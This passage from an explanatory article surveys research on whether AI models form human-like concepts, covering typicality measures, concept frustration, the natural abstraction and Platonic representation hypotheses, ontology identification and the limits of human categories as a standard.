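They compared people's typicality ratings with the similarity between each item's representation and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the type behind modern chatbots. This is weak evidence that such models lack the concept of a typical bird, because the measure gives one overall similarity and could miss information about typicality that a probe could find. The study also excluded leading commercial models because it needed access to internal representations.

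Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress their categories more than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = I + β × spread,

where I is the information, in bits, that an item's category gives about which item it is, spread is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their category, and β sets the balance. Eight items in two equal categories, for example, give log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. Part of this advantage follows from the method, because the clustering program chose the groups to make the spread small. A lower score also did not go with better performance on a standard exam, so people's less compact categories are not necessarily a defect.

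### Contradictions that reveal a missing concept

Sometimes the human list of concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But both distances can shrink at once if the traveller dives, because at depth d in an Earth of radius 1, the distances measured along a sphere at that depth add up to π(1 − d). The traveller cannot explain this without the concept of depth.

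The researchers look for similar conflicts in concept bottleneck models, which first estimate concepts that people have named and then base their answer only on those. They compare two named concepts, 1 and 2, with a direction j that a sparse autoencoder has found without labels. If Z₁₂ is the similarity of the named concepts and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to j, the three are "frustrated" when

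sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ).

In news headlines, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, so Z₁₂ is negative. Emotional intensity is positively correlated with both, so the product is positive and the signs conflict. Two things can each be moderately correlated with a third and still be negatively correlated with each other, so this isn't a logical contradiction. The conflict suggests that something besides the two named concepts affects how they are related.

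Ordinary similarity did not detect these conflicts reliably. Parisini and colleagues therefore gave more weight to directions that affect the answer, especially when a classifier is unsure. They tested this on detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns. In both tasks, adding the missing third concept to the model reduced the measured frustration between the other two. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each task, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew to conflict, so they have not yet shown that the method can find an unsuspected concept.

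### Whether capable learners converge

Researchers disagree about whether models need such corrections or will arrive at human concepts as they improve. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, predicts considerable convergence. It starts from the observation that most details of a system don't affect things far away from it. A tyre's pressure matters to the driver, for example, but the path of each air molecule inside it doesn't. If there are only a few useful summaries like pressure, very different learners should discover the same ones.

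Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related prediction, based on experiments, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that as vision and language models get larger, the models become more alike in which things they represent as close together or far apart. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog have a common cause, so a model of either kind could improve by representing that cause. They propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's world of ideal forms.

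Others expect advanced AI to think in concepts alien to people, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has argued. The best summary depends on what a learner can observe and what it has to do, and either can differ between a machine and a person. The CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, had only tiny pictures to learn from, so it had little basis for separating sharks from whales.

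Critics also dispute the evidence for convergence. Similarity analysis has general flaws, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after random shuffling, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found a link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models only with a measure based on shared neighbours.

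A reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), finds that models converge on how items are connected, both among neighbours and across the whole collection, but much less on the exact distances between them. So the remaining disagreement is partly about which kind of similarity matters.

Even strong agreement would not prove that the shared concepts are correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence. Models trained on similar data can learn the same spurious correlations.

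The AligNet results suggest that ordinary training is not enough, at least for image models of this size. Before retraining, the models were good at telling which two of three pictures came from the same category, but much worse at relating different categories. Models with different training objectives also had dissimilar representations, which became more alike only after the models learned from the same human-like judgements. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they compared models with each other rather than with people.

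### Finding human concepts inside a model

The dispute matters for ontology identification, the problem of finding human concepts inside a model's description of the world. In the diamond example, people would have to find the internal patterns that show the diamond is still in the vault. If natural abstractions exist, there may be a simple pattern. If not, the human concept might correspond to a complicated mixture of the model's concepts, or to nothing the model represents.

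A partial match may be the hardest case to notice. Mahner and colleagues checked their network's properties by marking the parts of pictures that affected each property, generating pictures that scored as high as possible on it, and editing colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely supported the names people had given the properties. Only a direct comparison with human judgements revealed discrepancies such as the cages in the "animal" property.

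AligNet avoids this problem by making a model's categories more like people's instead of translating the ones it already had. This could be a disadvantage for a model that contains more knowledge than people have, because some of its unfamiliar distinctions might be correct.

### People's categories as a standard

Human categories can be wrong. For centuries, many people counted whales as fish, and a model trained on their judgements would have learned to do the same. People also disagree with each other, and on the Levels triplets from three different categories, one person matched the majority of the others only 61.9% of the time. The participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited online, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between cultures.

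Models can learn stereotypes from what people write, and they could also learn them from human similarity judgements. If most people grouped a picture of a nurse with one of a woman rather than one of a man, the teacher would learn to do the same and pass the association on to every student. The experiments do not show how serious this would be, because the THINGS pictures are of objects, but AligNet has no step for separating knowledge from prejudice. The AligNet paper says that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, and leaves open how to learn from human knowledge without copying human flaws.

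Comparing the two sets of categories can also help correct the human categories. Four medical coding experts who examined a hospital dataset for Boggust and colleagues found that its labels did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Some mismatches came from known problems in the classification itself, a few of which the organization had recently addressed.
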